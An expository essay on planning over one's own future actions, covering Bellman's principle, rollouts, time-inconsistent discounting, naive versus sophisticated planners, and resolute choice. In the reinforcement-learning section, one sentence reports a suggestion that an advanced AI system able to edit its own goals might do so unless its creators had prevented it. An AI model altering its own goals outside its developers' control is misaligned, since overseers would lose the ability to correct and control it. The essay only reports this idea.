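# Planning over one's own future actions and predicting one's later choices

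## What it means for a planner to predict its own later choices

The value of a multi-step plan depends on what the planner will do at the later steps. A student who enrols in a three-year course relies on continuing to study, and a chess program that sacrifices a bishop relies on the moves it will make afterwards. Economists, philosophers, control engineers and AI researchers have all studied how a planner should account for its own future behaviour, mostly in separate literatures. They all ask whether planning well over a long period requires predicting one's own behaviour and, if so, in how much detail.

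A planner may need only a rough prediction of its later choice. Suppose option A gives 5 points for certain, while option B gives nothing by itself but leads to a second choice between 10 points and 0. Nobody would take the 0 on purpose, but whoever makes the second choice may be tired, tempted or mistaken. If they take the 10 with probability p, B is worth 10p points on average, so B is better exactly when p is above 0.5. The planner therefore needs to know only whether p is above or below 0.5. If p is 0.9, an estimate of 0.6 leads to the same choice as a perfect estimate. An estimate on the wrong side of 0.5 loses the difference between 10p and 5 on average, which is small when p is close to 0.5. Mistaking 0.55 for 0.45 loses half a point on average, while mistaking 0.9 for 0.4 loses four.

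Moral philosophers have debated choices with the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) opens with the example of a guest invited to an ex-partner's wedding. The best course is to accept and be pleasant, the second best is to decline, and the worst is to accept, get drunk and ruin the day, which is what the guest would freely do if she accepted. PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics* gives the general form: doing something well is best, not doing it is second best, and doing it badly, as the person would, is worst. Philosophers disagree about what the guest ought to do, and in particular whether her own future misbehavior can affect her obligations now. There is less to dispute about what would happen if she accepted, since her p is close to 0.

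### Backward induction and Bellman's principle

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A value function gives the total reward expected from a situation onward, given how the agent will act from there. Engineers who work with costs call it a cost-to-go. The horizon is the number of steps the plan looks ahead. Backward induction means solving the last choice first, then using that answer to solve the one before it, and so on back to the present.

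*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must cross a small grid from point a to point h at the least cost. From e, the direct step to h costs 8, but a detour through f and g costs 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, so the least cost of reaching h from e, called its cost-to-go, is 7. The step from d to e costs 3, so the cost-to-go at d is 10. At the start, the robot can step to d at a cost of 8 or to b at a cost of 5. The route through d has the lower total cost, 18 against 22, because the best continuation from b costs 17.

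Now suppose that the robot will reliably make the mistake of taking the direct step at e. The route through d then costs 19 instead of 18, but stepping to d is still right, as it is whenever the continuation from d costs less than 14. As with A and B, the planner needs to predict which side of a threshold its later choices will fall on.

Behind the calculation stands the principle of optimality, which Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, stated as a property of every optimal policy: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to. In symbols, with rewards in place of costs,

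V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + V(s′) ],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and s′ is the state that follows. The argument for it is short. If the tail of an optimal plan were not itself the best available from that point, the planner could swap in a better tail and improve the whole, so the plan would not have been optimal after all.

Bellman concluded from this that, for anyone who knows what to do now, "it is never necessary to know the decisions required at subsequent times." That is true of carrying out a policy, but finding one involves a self-prediction. The V(s′) on the right-hand side of the equation is the return from acting optimally later on, which assumes that the later chooser will do the best thing available by the planner's own standard.

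If the later chooser has the same goals, beliefs and ability as the planner, that assumption is correct, and predicting the later choice is the same task as working out the best action, so the planner doesn't need to study itself separately. Several policies may be optimal, but as Bellman noted, the optimal return is unique, so the planner can know that return without knowing which of two equally good actions it will take.

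"Same beliefs" needs qualifying, because a later chooser has usually seen more than the planner has. An open-loop plan fixes the later actions now, while a closed-loop plan lets them depend on what the agent observes on the way. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid that a gust of wind pushes off course. A robot with a fixed list of moves continues with the list and misses the goal, while one with an action for every square recovers. When nothing is uncertain, the two kinds of plan produce identical behavior.

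Designs between open-loop and closed-loop planning are common. For example, a planner can compute a fixed path in advance and add a controller that corrects deviations from it. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore treats the distinction as a spectrum. Under an open-loop plan, the plan itself is the forecast of the agent's later actions, provided the agent sticks to it. Under a closed-loop plan, no single list of later actions exists yet, so the planner has to work with a rule for choosing them, or with a summary of what that rule will achieve. New information alone does not break Bellman's equivalence, because the planner can consider what it would do after each possible observation.

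### When a separate prediction is needed

The equivalence fails when the later chooser's goals, beliefs or ability differ from the planner's. The argument for Bellman's principle assumes that the planner can replace the tail of a plan with a better one, which it cannot do if its later self will not carry out the new tail.

Goals are the most studied case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who wants to save for retirement and who, as each chance to save comes near, prefers one more trivial indulgence. At a distance the larger, later reward looks better; close up, the smaller one overtakes it. Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before the Sirens came within earshot, had predicted a change of this kind and planned around it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) makes the split explicit by treating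 each period's decision as the work of a different copy of the agent, which chooses and then hands over control to the next copy. (A naive planner assumes that the later copies will carry out today's plan, and a sophisticated one predicts what they will choose.)

Differences in belief and ability between a planner and its later self get less attention than differences in goals, but are just as common. A traveller who knows that a bridge is closed, but expects to have forgotten by the time she reaches the turning, should not plan as if she will remember. A chess player with thirty seconds left may know that his position is winning in theory but that he will not find the winning line in time. Although his goals stay the same, he does better to head for a simpler ending.

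In all these cases, the planner should replace the optimal V(s′) with the value of the policy that the later chooser will follow. In the opening example, the optimal value of the second choice is 10 and the actual value is 10p. A planner that uses 10 always takes B, which is a mistake whenever p is below 0.5.

Predicting its own later choices can help a planner make up for differences between itself and its later self, but it can also save computation when there are no differences. Exact backward induction computes a value for every possible state at every step, and Gammelli and colleagues point out that this becomes infeasible when states are continuous or very numerous. A planner that cannot do the full calculation needs a figure that takes less computation to stand for its later choices.

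### Five grades of self-prediction

From here on, a self-prediction is any quantity a planner uses that carries information about its own later actions, even if nothing labels it as being about the planner. Self-predictions vary in detail, and most fall into one of five grades.

At the lowest level, an agent doesn't predict its later choices at all. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, a "model-free" agent learns without a model of its surroundings. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) describes how, once training ends, the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) stays fixed, and the agent looks up the action for its current state. Training may well have relied on predictions of future reward, but the lookup doesn't use any. Such an agent puts Bellman's remark into practice, and it works as long as the stored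 policy suits the situations it encounters.

The next grade of prediction is a single number, such as the probability p or the score that AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and other games, gives a position at the end of its search. The score carries information about how the program will play from there but doesn't specify any later moves. A planner can have good reason to give a position a high score without knowing which moves will justify it, because it expects to have time to find them.

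A planner needs a few separate summary figures when it cannot know in advance how it will have to combine them. Suppose that the later chooser in option B takes d days on average, and that each day reduces the payoff by 1. The planner then compares 10p − d with 5, and a single stored value for B is enough. If the reduction per day varies from one occasion to the next, the planner has to store p and d separately. For the same reason, a builder who quotes for jobs needs separate estimates of hours, materials and the chance of a botched finish.

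A stand-in policy is a simple rule that the planner uses in simulation in place of its own later behavior. The backgammon program TD-Gammon used a fixed policy this way to play simulated games, called rollouts, from each candidate move, and then compared the results. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that TD-Gammon plays much better with rollouts than without them.

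In a rollout, the planner predicts its later choices by assuming it will follow a base policy. This prediction is false, because at its next turn the planner will run another rollout and probably choose something better. Even so, the planner does at least as well from every state as the base policy would have done, a guarantee that *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states in terms of cost. At each step the planner picks an action at least as good as the base policy's, assuming the base policy takes over afterwards, and the later steps can only improve on what the base policy would have achieved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that looking ahead with an arbitrary value estimate, which need not be the value of any actual policy, has no such guarantee.

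The guarantee is modest, as the opening example shows. Suppose the stand-in takes the 10 only four times in ten. The planner then values option B at 4, so it chooses A and earns 5, which is no worse than the stand-in could have done. But if it had chosen B, it would have compared 10 with 0 at the second choice and taken the 10. Because it was too pessimistic about its own later choice, it earns half of what it could have. A better stand-in also does not necessarily produce a better planner. According to *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021), the theory guarantees an improvement over whichever base policy the planner used, but it does not rank the planners that result from two different base policies.

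The most detailed grade of self-prediction is a forecast of each action. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could run in full, has one model of its environment and another of its own policy, and it rates each available action by letting the two models interact. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes it as an extreme case in which this interaction replaces planning entirely, and suggests that people are in a similar position, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following. A stand-in policy also gives an action for every situation, but a forecast is meant to be accurate, and the agent revises it as it observes its own actions.

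### Self-prediction and self-concept

None of these grades requires the planner to have a self-concept, meaning a representation of itself as a particular thing in the world, to which it can attach facts learned from outside. AlphaZero's score for a position depends on how well the program plays, but nothing in the score refers to AlphaZero as one system among others. A person who reads that people of her age and habits usually abandon their gym membership by March can apply the statistic to herself and lower her p. A bare value function has no way to represent such a fact about itself and changes only with more training.

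A planner can also know who it is and still mispredict its later choices, as most people who buy a gym membership do.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes something in between. According to the paper, Self-AIXI has separate beliefs about its own policy and about the world, so it cannot use what it learns about one to learn about the other. The paper's proposed embedded agent treats itself as part of the universe it predicts, and its beliefs about the two can be linked. It could therefore learn about a copy of itself in its surroundings by observing itself. Its value estimates also account for future improvements to its policy, whereas the usual value function in model-free learning assumes that the current policy stays fixed. This is much closer to a self-concept, though linked beliefs alone do not amount to recognizing a particular agent in the world as itself.

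### What each kind of evidence can establish

The evidence on whether planners need self-predictions comes from several fields, and it does not all bear on the same claim.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that do not. The 2025 theorem establishes that the agent has a model of what actions do to the world, but leaves open whether it also represents which actions it will take.

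AlphaZero shows that coarse estimates of later play, combined with search, are enough for very strong Go and chess. It does not show that coarser estimates or less search would have failed. It also provides little evidence about planners whose goals change, because its later moves serve the same goal as its present ones.

An experimenter can record a person's forecast of their own choice, wait, and compare it with what they choose, sometimes with the person's own money at stake. This measures how wrong people are about themselves and, when money is at stake, how much their errors cost them. But an experimenter can't remove a person's self-concept to test whether they plan worse without it.

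*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts an agent as planning only if it forms plans (sequences of potential future actions), evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and lets them influence what it does. Finding a pattern in an agent's artificial network that matches its later actions supports the first condition at most. To test the third, a researcher has to alter the pattern and see whether the agent's behavior changes. Such an experiment can show that one network uses a self-prediction on one task, but other networks may manage the same task differently.

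Behavioral tests are the easiest to run. A tester asks a system what it will do, or whether it will succeed, and then lets it try. These tests measure how accurate the system's forecasts are, but they do not show whether it uses those forecasts when it plans. A planner can act on a quantity it cannot report, and it can also give an accurate forecast when asked without using it to plan.

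## Models of planners whose preferences change over time

Economists have studied in detail planners whose preferences change over time. In their models, the planner forgets nothing and meets no surprises, and only the weight it gives to each date changes as that date approaches. Two planners can then have identical preferences and differ only in what they predict about their own later choices, which makes it possible to work out exactly how much a prediction helps or harms the planner who makes it.

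### Geometric, hyperbolic and beta-delta discounting

A discount function D(x) gives the weight that an agent puts on a reward x periods from now. Under geometric discounting, also known as exponential discounting,

D(x) = δ^x, with δ between 0 and 1,

so every further period of delay takes the same proportion off the value of a reward. Under hyperbolic discounting,

D(x) = 1 / (1 + kx), with k above 0,

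the first periods of delay cost much more than later ones. With k = 1, as Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, point out, a delay of one period halves the value of a reward that is available now, but takes only one eleventh off a reward that is nine periods away.

That difference can reverse a choice. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent with k = 1 that can have 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent prefers to wait. On Tuesday the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16. Under geometric discounting, both values would have grown by the same factor overnight, and their order would not have changed.

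Geometric discounting is still the standard assumption in economics, but economists who want to model such reversals mostly use a third formula. It puts the whole reversal into a single break between now and later:

D(0) = 1, and D(x) = βδ^x for every x above 0.

Here δ is ordinary patience, and β is the present bias. If β is 1, the formula reduces to geometric discounting. If β is 1/2, anything that happens now counts twice as much relative to anything that happens later. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) admit that economists adopted the formula largely because it was easy to work with, and that few studies compare it directly with the hyperbolic one. They still think it is closer to the psychology than the hyperbolic formula, because they believe nearly all of the inconsistency is a bias toward the present moment.

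They also give a simple argument against geometric discounting as a description of people. Someone who discounts geometrically and cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow would give a day one year away a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026. Nobody cares forty times more about now than about a year from now. If instead β = 0.99 and δ is close to 1, a person can be slightly impatient today and still save for retirement.

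### Which discount functions keep a plan optimal

In the mid-1950s the economist Robert Strotz showed that, among discount functions that depend only on the delay, only the geometric one is time consistent. A reward x + 1 periods away has weight D(x + 1) today and D(x) tomorrow. For the agent to rank all plans tomorrow as it ranks them today, every weight must change overnight by the same factor. So there is a constant γ such that D(x + 1) = γD(x) for every x, which makes D(x) proportional to γ^x.

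Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, drop the restriction to delay and let the discount function change with the agent's age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a constant α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t from k onward.

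The later self may care more or less about everything that remains, but to always agree with the earlier self's plan, it must give the remaining dates the same relative weights. Its values are then the earlier self's values multiplied by a constant, which does not change which plan is best. If the relative weight of two dates has shifted, someone can offer the agent a choice between a reward at one date and a reward at the other, sized so that the two selves disagree about which to take.

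Many discount functions other than the geometric one pass this test. For example, an agent is consistent if it counts every reward equally until a fixed date and ignores everything afterwards, but not if it always looks two steps ahead, because its final date then moves with it. Lattimore and Hutter put such a two-step agent in an environment where stopping at the first step gives a reward of 1/2, stopping at the second gives 2/3, at the third 3/4, and so on. At every step, stopping next time would give slightly more than stopping now, so the agent waits forever and receives nothing. A short lookahead can therefore make a planner time-inconsistent even if its designer never intended its preferences to change. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth have this feature, but Lattimore and Hutter suggest that it rarely does them serious harm because most games do not arrange rewards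 this way. They also prove that the loss from inconsistency is no larger than the summed differences between successive discount functions, plus a small remainder for the distant future, so rounding errors in a consistent agent do little damage.

A model of an agent that knows its discounting will change can treat each later self as another player in a game. Suppose the first self gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3, and the second self gives weights of 3 and 1 to rewards at steps 2 and 3. At step 1, the agent can stop for a reward of 4, which the first self values at 8. Or it can collect 1 and continue, then choose between a reward of 3 at step 2 and a reward of 1 at step 2 followed by 3 at step 3. The first self values continuing and then waiting for the later reward at 2 + 1 + 6 = 9. But the second self values taking the 3 immediately at 9 and waiting at 6, so it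 takes the 3, and the first self gets only 2 + 3 = 5. A naive planner continues, expecting 9, and gets 5. A sophisticated planner, which has to predict only the second self's choice between two options, stops and gets 8.

The general form of this solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy under which no self, at any point, would gain by being the only one to deviate. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists even with infinitely many selves, provided that the number of actions is finite and the far future carries little value. There may be several. The two-step agent above has one equilibrium in which it stops on odd-numbered steps and another in which it stops on even-numbered steps. If it expects to stop on even steps, it should wait on odd steps, and vice versa. Complete knowledge of its own preferences doesn't tell this agent what it will do, because either prediction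 comes true if all the selves share it. The first self could pick the equilibrium it prefers, since it moves first, but Lattimore and Hutter describe the general question of how the selves would settle on one as surprisingly little studied.

### When an accurate self-prediction helps and when it hurts

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) contains the best-known examples. An agent has to do a task exactly once in the next four weeks. Each week it can do the task or wait, and it cannot commit itself to a particular later week. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the agent gives full weight to whatever happens this week and half weight to whatever happens later.

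In the first case, the task is a report, and writing it means missing that Saturday's film. The films get better each week, so the utility lost rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13. The reward for the report arrives later and is the same whichever week the agent chooses, so it doesn't affect the choice.

A time-consistent planner (β = 1) writes the report in week 1, at a cost of 3.

A naive planner compares a loss of 3 now with the smallest later loss, which is 5 but counts for half, or 2.5, so it waits. In week 2 it compares 5 with half of 8, which is 4, and waits again. In week 3 it compares 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and waits again. It writes the report in week 4 and misses the best film.

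A sophisticated planner reasons backward from the last week. In week 4 it would have to write the report. In week 3 it would compare 8 with 6.5, which is half of 13, and wait. In week 2 it would therefore know that waiting leads to 13, compare 5 with 6.5, and write the report. In week 1 it foresees this, compares 3 with half of 5, and waits one week. It ends up with 5, which is slightly worse than the best outcome and much better than 13.

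The second case uses the same films, but the agent has a coupon for one of them, so 3, 5, 8 and 13 are immediate rewards. A time-consistent planner waits for the film worth 13.

The naive planner expects to do the same. In week 1 it compares 3 with 6.5 and waits, and in week 2 it compares 5 with 6.5 and waits. In week 3 it compares 8 with 6.5 and gives in, so it gets 8.

The sophisticated planner knows that in week 3 it would give in and take the film worth 8. In week 2 it would therefore compare 5 with half of 8 and take the film worth 5. So in week 1 it compares 3 with half of 5 and takes the film worth 3, the worst of the four.

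Both planners have the same preferences, but the one that predicts itself correctly gets less than half as much as the naive one. The naive planner's result is better even by the biased weights of the week-1 self, under which a film worth 8 two weeks later counts as 4, which is more than 3. The naive planner does better because it mispredicts its later choices and so turns down two temptations that it would have accepted with an accurate forecast.

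What hurts the sophisticated planner is the combination of an accurate forecast and no means of acting on it except to choose earlier. If the week-1 self could commit itself to the third or fourth film, it would, and the forecast would then be what prompted it to do so. (Defenders of resolute choice argue that it could simply keep to the better plan.)

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a sophisticated planner never acts later than a naive one, whether costs or rewards are immediate. When costs are immediate, sophistication can only help, judged by the long-run total that weighs all weeks equally. When rewards are immediate, sophistication often hurts, though it can also help the planner take a modest reward early and so avoid a large temptation with a larger delayed cost.

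A sophisticated planner can even act sooner than a planner with no bias. In another of their examples, a paper is worth 12 if the agent writes it on Friday and 18 if it writes it on Saturday or Sunday. Writing it means missing sport worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best, with a net gain of 10, against 9 on Friday and 5 on Sunday. But on Saturday the biased agent, which counts later rewards and costs at half their value, would put the work off until Sunday, because writing that day would seem worth 18/2 − 8 = 1 and waiting would seem worth 5/2 = 2.5. Knowing this, the sophisticated planner writes the paper on Friday, and its behavior shows no sign of a bias toward the present.

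Correctly predicting one's later choice makes no difference when no earlier decision depends on the prediction. *Sophisticated present bias*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of an agent choosing between $100 next week and $110 the week after, with β and δ both 0.95 and a chance to reconsider next week. The naive agent plans to wait for the $110 and the sophisticated agent knows that it won't wait, but both end up taking the $100.

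### Worst cases over longer plans

Four-week examples don't show how bad the outcome can get when a plan has many steps. In 2014, Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren introduced a general model of such plans. They represent a task as a network of points joined by one-way links, each with a cost, and the agent has to travel from a start to a goal. At each point, the agent multiplies the costs of the links leading out of that point by b, which is 1/β, and counts all later costs at face value.

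In this model a naive planner's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Suppose b = 2, and a job costs 1 today, with the cost growing by a factor of 1.9 each day. The planner counts today's cost double, so waiting until tomorrow always seems to cost less, and the planner always believes that it will do the job then. If it does the job after ten postponements, the cost is about 613 instead of 1.

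A sophisticated planner cannot do nearly so badly. Kleinberg, Oren and Manish Raghavan prove in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* that its total cost is never more than b times the lowest possible cost, however large the network. The proof works back from the goal. Assume that the bound holds from every later point. If the agent takes the first link of a lowest-cost route, its bias multiplies the cost of that link by at most b, and its later selves incur at most b times the lowest possible cost from there. The perceived cost of this option is therefore at most b times the true optimum. The agent chooses a different link only if it looks at least as good, and the actual cost is never more than the perceived cost, so the bound also holds from the current point.

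The bound does not make sophistication better on every task. In another example with b = 2, one route costs 100 now and 1 for a last step, which rises to 1.99 if the agent delays it. The other route costs nothing now and 201.98 later. The naive planner sees the first route as 200 + 1 = 201 and takes it, but then delays the last step, for a total cost of 101.99. The sophisticated planner foresees the delay but still doubles the immediate cost. It therefore sees the first route as 200 + 1.99 = 201.99 and takes the second, which costs 201.98, nearly twice the naive planner's total.

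For immediate rewards the ranking reverses, as it did with the films. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that a naive planner always collects at least 1/b of the best possible reward, while a sophisticated one may collect an exponentially small share. For example, if b = 2 and a reward starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 each day for ten days, the sophisticated planner takes 1 on the first day because it foresees that every later self would take what is on offer. If the final reward were 6 percent larger, the self on the day before would wait for it, and so would every earlier self, so the planner would collect about 650. The first day's choice depends entirely on predicting a choice nine days later that is close to a tie. A rough forecast is good enough only when the later self would clearly prefer one option.

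A sophisticated planner also never starts a task that it will abandon, but its foresight can lead it to refuse a project that it would accept for a smaller reward. Suppose that starting a project costs 3 today and that the agent can finish it for 3 tomorrow or for 5 the day after. With b = 2 and a reward of 9, the agent knows that it would not finish on the last day, because the cost of 5 would feel like 10. It would therefore finish tomorrow, so the perceived cost today is 6 + 3 = 9 and the project is worth starting. With a reward of 10, the agent would be willing to finish on the last day, so tomorrow's self would put the work off. The perceived cost today rises to 6 + 5 = 11, and the agent refuses the project.

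### Partly wrong beliefs about one's own bias

Between the two extremes are planners that know they have a present bias but are wrong about its strength. In the network model, such an agent has a true bias of b but plans as if its later selves had a bias of b′. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* contains a proof that a pessimist, with b′ above b, incurs a total cost of at most b′ times the optimum. An optimist, with b′ below b, can do as badly as a fully naive agent, even if the underestimate is tiny, when the costs rise at the right rate.

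That is a worst case over all possible tasks, and the paper leaves the average case open. In a given task, a moderate error may be harmless. In the report example, the true β is 1/2. A planner that believes its later selves have a β of 0.6 still predicts correctly that it would put off the report in week 3, since 8 is more than 0.6 × 13 = 7.8. It therefore writes the report in week 2, as it would with accurate beliefs. A planner that believes 0.65 wrongly predicts that it would write the report in week 3, since 8 is less than 8.45, and it ends up incurring the full 13. A planner that believes 0.3 wrongly predicts that if it waits at all, it will wait until the end. It writes the report in week 1 and incurs 3, which is less than the planner with accurate beliefs incurs.

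So the planner doesn't need the exact value of β. It needs only one number, the time at which it will act if it waits, and in this example any belief about β from about 0.39 to 0.61 gives the right answer. The sophisticated planner, however, finds that number by predicting its choice at every later point. With one bias, this calculation is quick even on a large network. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) adds a sunk-cost bias, a reluctance to abandon something one has already invested in, and shows that planning is then computationally hard in general for an agent aware of both biases.

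Their gym example shows what such an agent can gain. A yoga class is worth 19 in the long run. A basic membership costs 1, and the class then costs 12 in money and effort. A deluxe membership costs 4, and the class then costs 10. The agent has b = 2 and feels half of any wasted payment as a loss. With the basic membership, it would skip the class, since going would feel like 19 − 2 × 12 = −5 and skipping like −0.5. With the deluxe membership, it would go, since going would feel like 19 − 2 × 10 = −1 and skipping like −2. An agent that foresees both reactions buys the deluxe membership because its dislike of waste will then make it attend.

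### Equilibria among successive selves in reinforcement learning

Standard reinforcement learning relies on Bellman's principle, so it has problems when the agent's goals change. The usual procedure improves a policy by switching the action in each state to one with a higher value, and each switch also improves outcomes for all earlier states. With time-inconsistent goals, a switch that is better by the agent's goals at step 10 may be worse by its goals at step 1.

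Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, take the sophisticated planner's approach. Their method, backward policy iteration, works from the last decision to the first. Each self chooses its best action while taking the policy of its later selves as fixed, and Lesmana and Pun show that the procedure ends at an equilibrium. They test it on an investor who wants high expected wealth and low variance. Her goals shift because she measures variance around a new expectation as some of the uncertainty resolves, rather than because of impatience. She may therefore no longer prefer the trade-off she chose at the start.

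Lesmana and Pun prefer an equilibrium to a plan fixed at the start because an agent acting for a person in a changing environment should be able to reconsider without overturning its own plan. However, an equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and in the coupon example the equilibrium policy ends with the worst film.

Another approach removes the disagreement between selves. Moghimi and colleagues let the agent discount hyperbolically, or in any other way that never gives a later date more weight, but they measure delay from the start of the task and let the policy use the elapsed time. A reward at step 50 then has the same weight relative to one at step 51 whether the agent is at step 1 or step 49, which satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition. Moghimi and colleagues criticize a 2019 system by William Fedus and colleagues for combining hyperbolic discounting with a policy that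 ignored elapsed time, and report that their own version performs better on Atari video games. Their agent doesn't need to forecast a changed self separately, because its later selves rank the remaining plans as the first one did. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an advanced AI system able to edit its own goals might make the same change to itself, unless its creators had prevented such edits or the system placed some value on leaving its goals alone.

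### Where the belief about oneself comes from

All of these models take the planner's belief about itself as given. A modeler sets β, then sets what the planner believes β to be. Lattimore and Hutter's equilibrium agent has to know all its future discount functions at every step. Lesmana and Pun assume that an agent aware of its inconsistency knows the sources from the beginning, because they consider those sources internal to the agent. In 1999 O'Donoghue and Rabin complained that economists had been assuming either naive or sophisticated beliefs without justifying the choice. They worked out the consequences of both assumptions but did not settle which is true of people.

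The planners in these models also don't learn about themselves. By the third Saturday, the naive planner has twice planned to write the report the following week and then not done it, yet it predicts its next choice as confidently as before. A real agent might notice the pattern, and might also draw the wrong lesson from it, but the models don't include either process.

Observing behavior does not easily fill the gap. In their 2015 review, O'Donoghue and Rabin discuss people who keep buying snacks in small packets although large ones are cheaper. A sophisticated buyer might do this to stop herself from overeating at home, but a naive buyer might do it because each time she predicts that she won't want much. To tell the two buyers apart, an economist needs choices that reveal what people expect of themselves, and they report that clean data of that kind have been hard to find. Some experimenters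 have instead asked people directly for their forecasts.

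## Arguments for keeping to a plan instead of predicting departures from it

In the economic models, a sophisticated planner can predict what its later selves will choose but can influence them only by acting earlier. Several philosophers think this leaves out people's ability to make a plan and keep to it. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice and gave his fullest account of it in a 1990 book.

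*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who likes to watch television during her coffee break. At the start of the break she prefers one episode to none, and none to two, because two would leave her work undone. After the first episode she prefers two to one, and one to none. After the break she returns to her original ranking.

A naive planner starts the first episode intending to stop, then watches the second too, which is the outcome she originally ranked worst. A sophisticated planner foresees this, so she sees her real choice as between no episodes and two, and watches none. A resolute planner watches one episode and stops. The sophisticated planner accurately predicts what she would do, but acting on that prediction leaves her with an outcome that she ranks, before, during and after the break, below watching one episode.

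### Two readings of resoluteness

On one reading, resoluteness is the power to commit oneself internally to a plan. A resolute viewer who planned to watch one episode stops after it, even though she still wants another. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, treat resolve as a distinct rational capacity to maintain one's intentions. Someone who lacks it can be weak-willed even when she does what she judges best at the time.

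On the other reading, the plan changes what the viewer prefers. Without a plan, she would choose to watch a second episode, but because she has planned to watch only one, she now prefers to stop and needs no willpower to do so.

According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen describes the earlier self as adopting a rule that shapes the agent's later preferences, but he also says the later self has an incentive to keep a resolution that its own preferences oppose. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* defends another view, that a resolution changes the agent's reasons, whatever she wants. It uses Sartre's example of a gambler who resolves to stop and then loses his resolve at the table. On this view, he acts irrationally because he ignores a reason that he created by resolving.

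To predict her later choice, the viewer needs to know different things under the two main readings. If the plan changes her preferences, her later self agrees with it, so she only needs to work out the best plan. If she instead has to overcome a preference for the second episode, she also needs to know whether her resolve is strong enough.

### Whether the later self has a reason to keep the plan

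Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* begins with the worry that commitment is either redundant or irrational. If stopping is best after the first episode, the viewer doesn't need a commitment to stop. If it isn't, it is hard to see why she should stop.

The philosopher David Gauthier answered that we should assess whole ways of deliberating, and call an act rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it. He used the example of two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. The second farmer will help with the first harvest only if he expects help in return, but once the first farmer has his crop in, he gains nothing by returning the favor. Both do better if the first farmer can sincerely promise to help, so Gauthier recommended a way of deliberating that leads him to keep such promises. Before acting, the farmer asks whether he will do better by keeping his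 word than if he had never given it. The viewer can ask the same about her resolution. Without it she would have watched nothing, and even when tempted she prefers one episode to none, so she should stop after one.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* objects that the farmers' preferences stay fixed while the viewer's change. Fixed preferences provide a single standard for judging ways of deliberating. After the first episode, the way of deliberating that best satisfies the viewer's current preferences lets her watch two. Gauthier later pointed out that even a tempted person usually wants to resist similar temptations in the future. But she would most like a rule of resisting with an exception for today.

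McClennen argued instead that the successive selves cooperate. Each prefers one episode to none, so each gains from a rule that makes one episode possible. The 2017 paper replies that this depends on how separate the selves are. If they are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the arrangement. She is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbor, hoping for help in return, has finished the farmer's harvest without being asked. If they are one person, she has changed her mind, and people don't usually keep acting on preferences they no longer have.

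The paper concludes that most arguments of this kind fail or are unnecessary. If what the viewer really wants changes during the break, no fixed standard favors stopping. If it stays the same and she is only briefly confused about it, watching the second episode is an ordinary mistake that can be explained without a theory of resolve. The paper allows one exception, when her underlying desires permit either ranking, because a policy of keeping to one of them could then save her from watching nothing.

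These objections concern whether the later self is rationally required to stop, not whether she will. If the viewer knows from experience that she stops, she can safely start the first episode, even if no argument shows that stopping is rational. The dispute matters more to a planner who predicts her later choices by asking what it would be rational to do. She cannot make that prediction until she knows whether it is rational to keep to the plan or to give in to the temptation.

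### Changes of plan under risk

An agent can also depart from its plan when its tastes stay the same, if it ranks risks in certain ways. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, works through an example that McClennen took from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An agent prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400.

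These preferences violate the independence axiom, one of the standard assumptions behind maximizing expected utility. The axiom requires an agent that prefers A to B to also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B, provided that the alternative prize is the same in both cases. The second pair of options is a 34 percent chance of the $2,400 and a 34 percent chance of the gamble, since 34/100 × 33/34 = 33/100.

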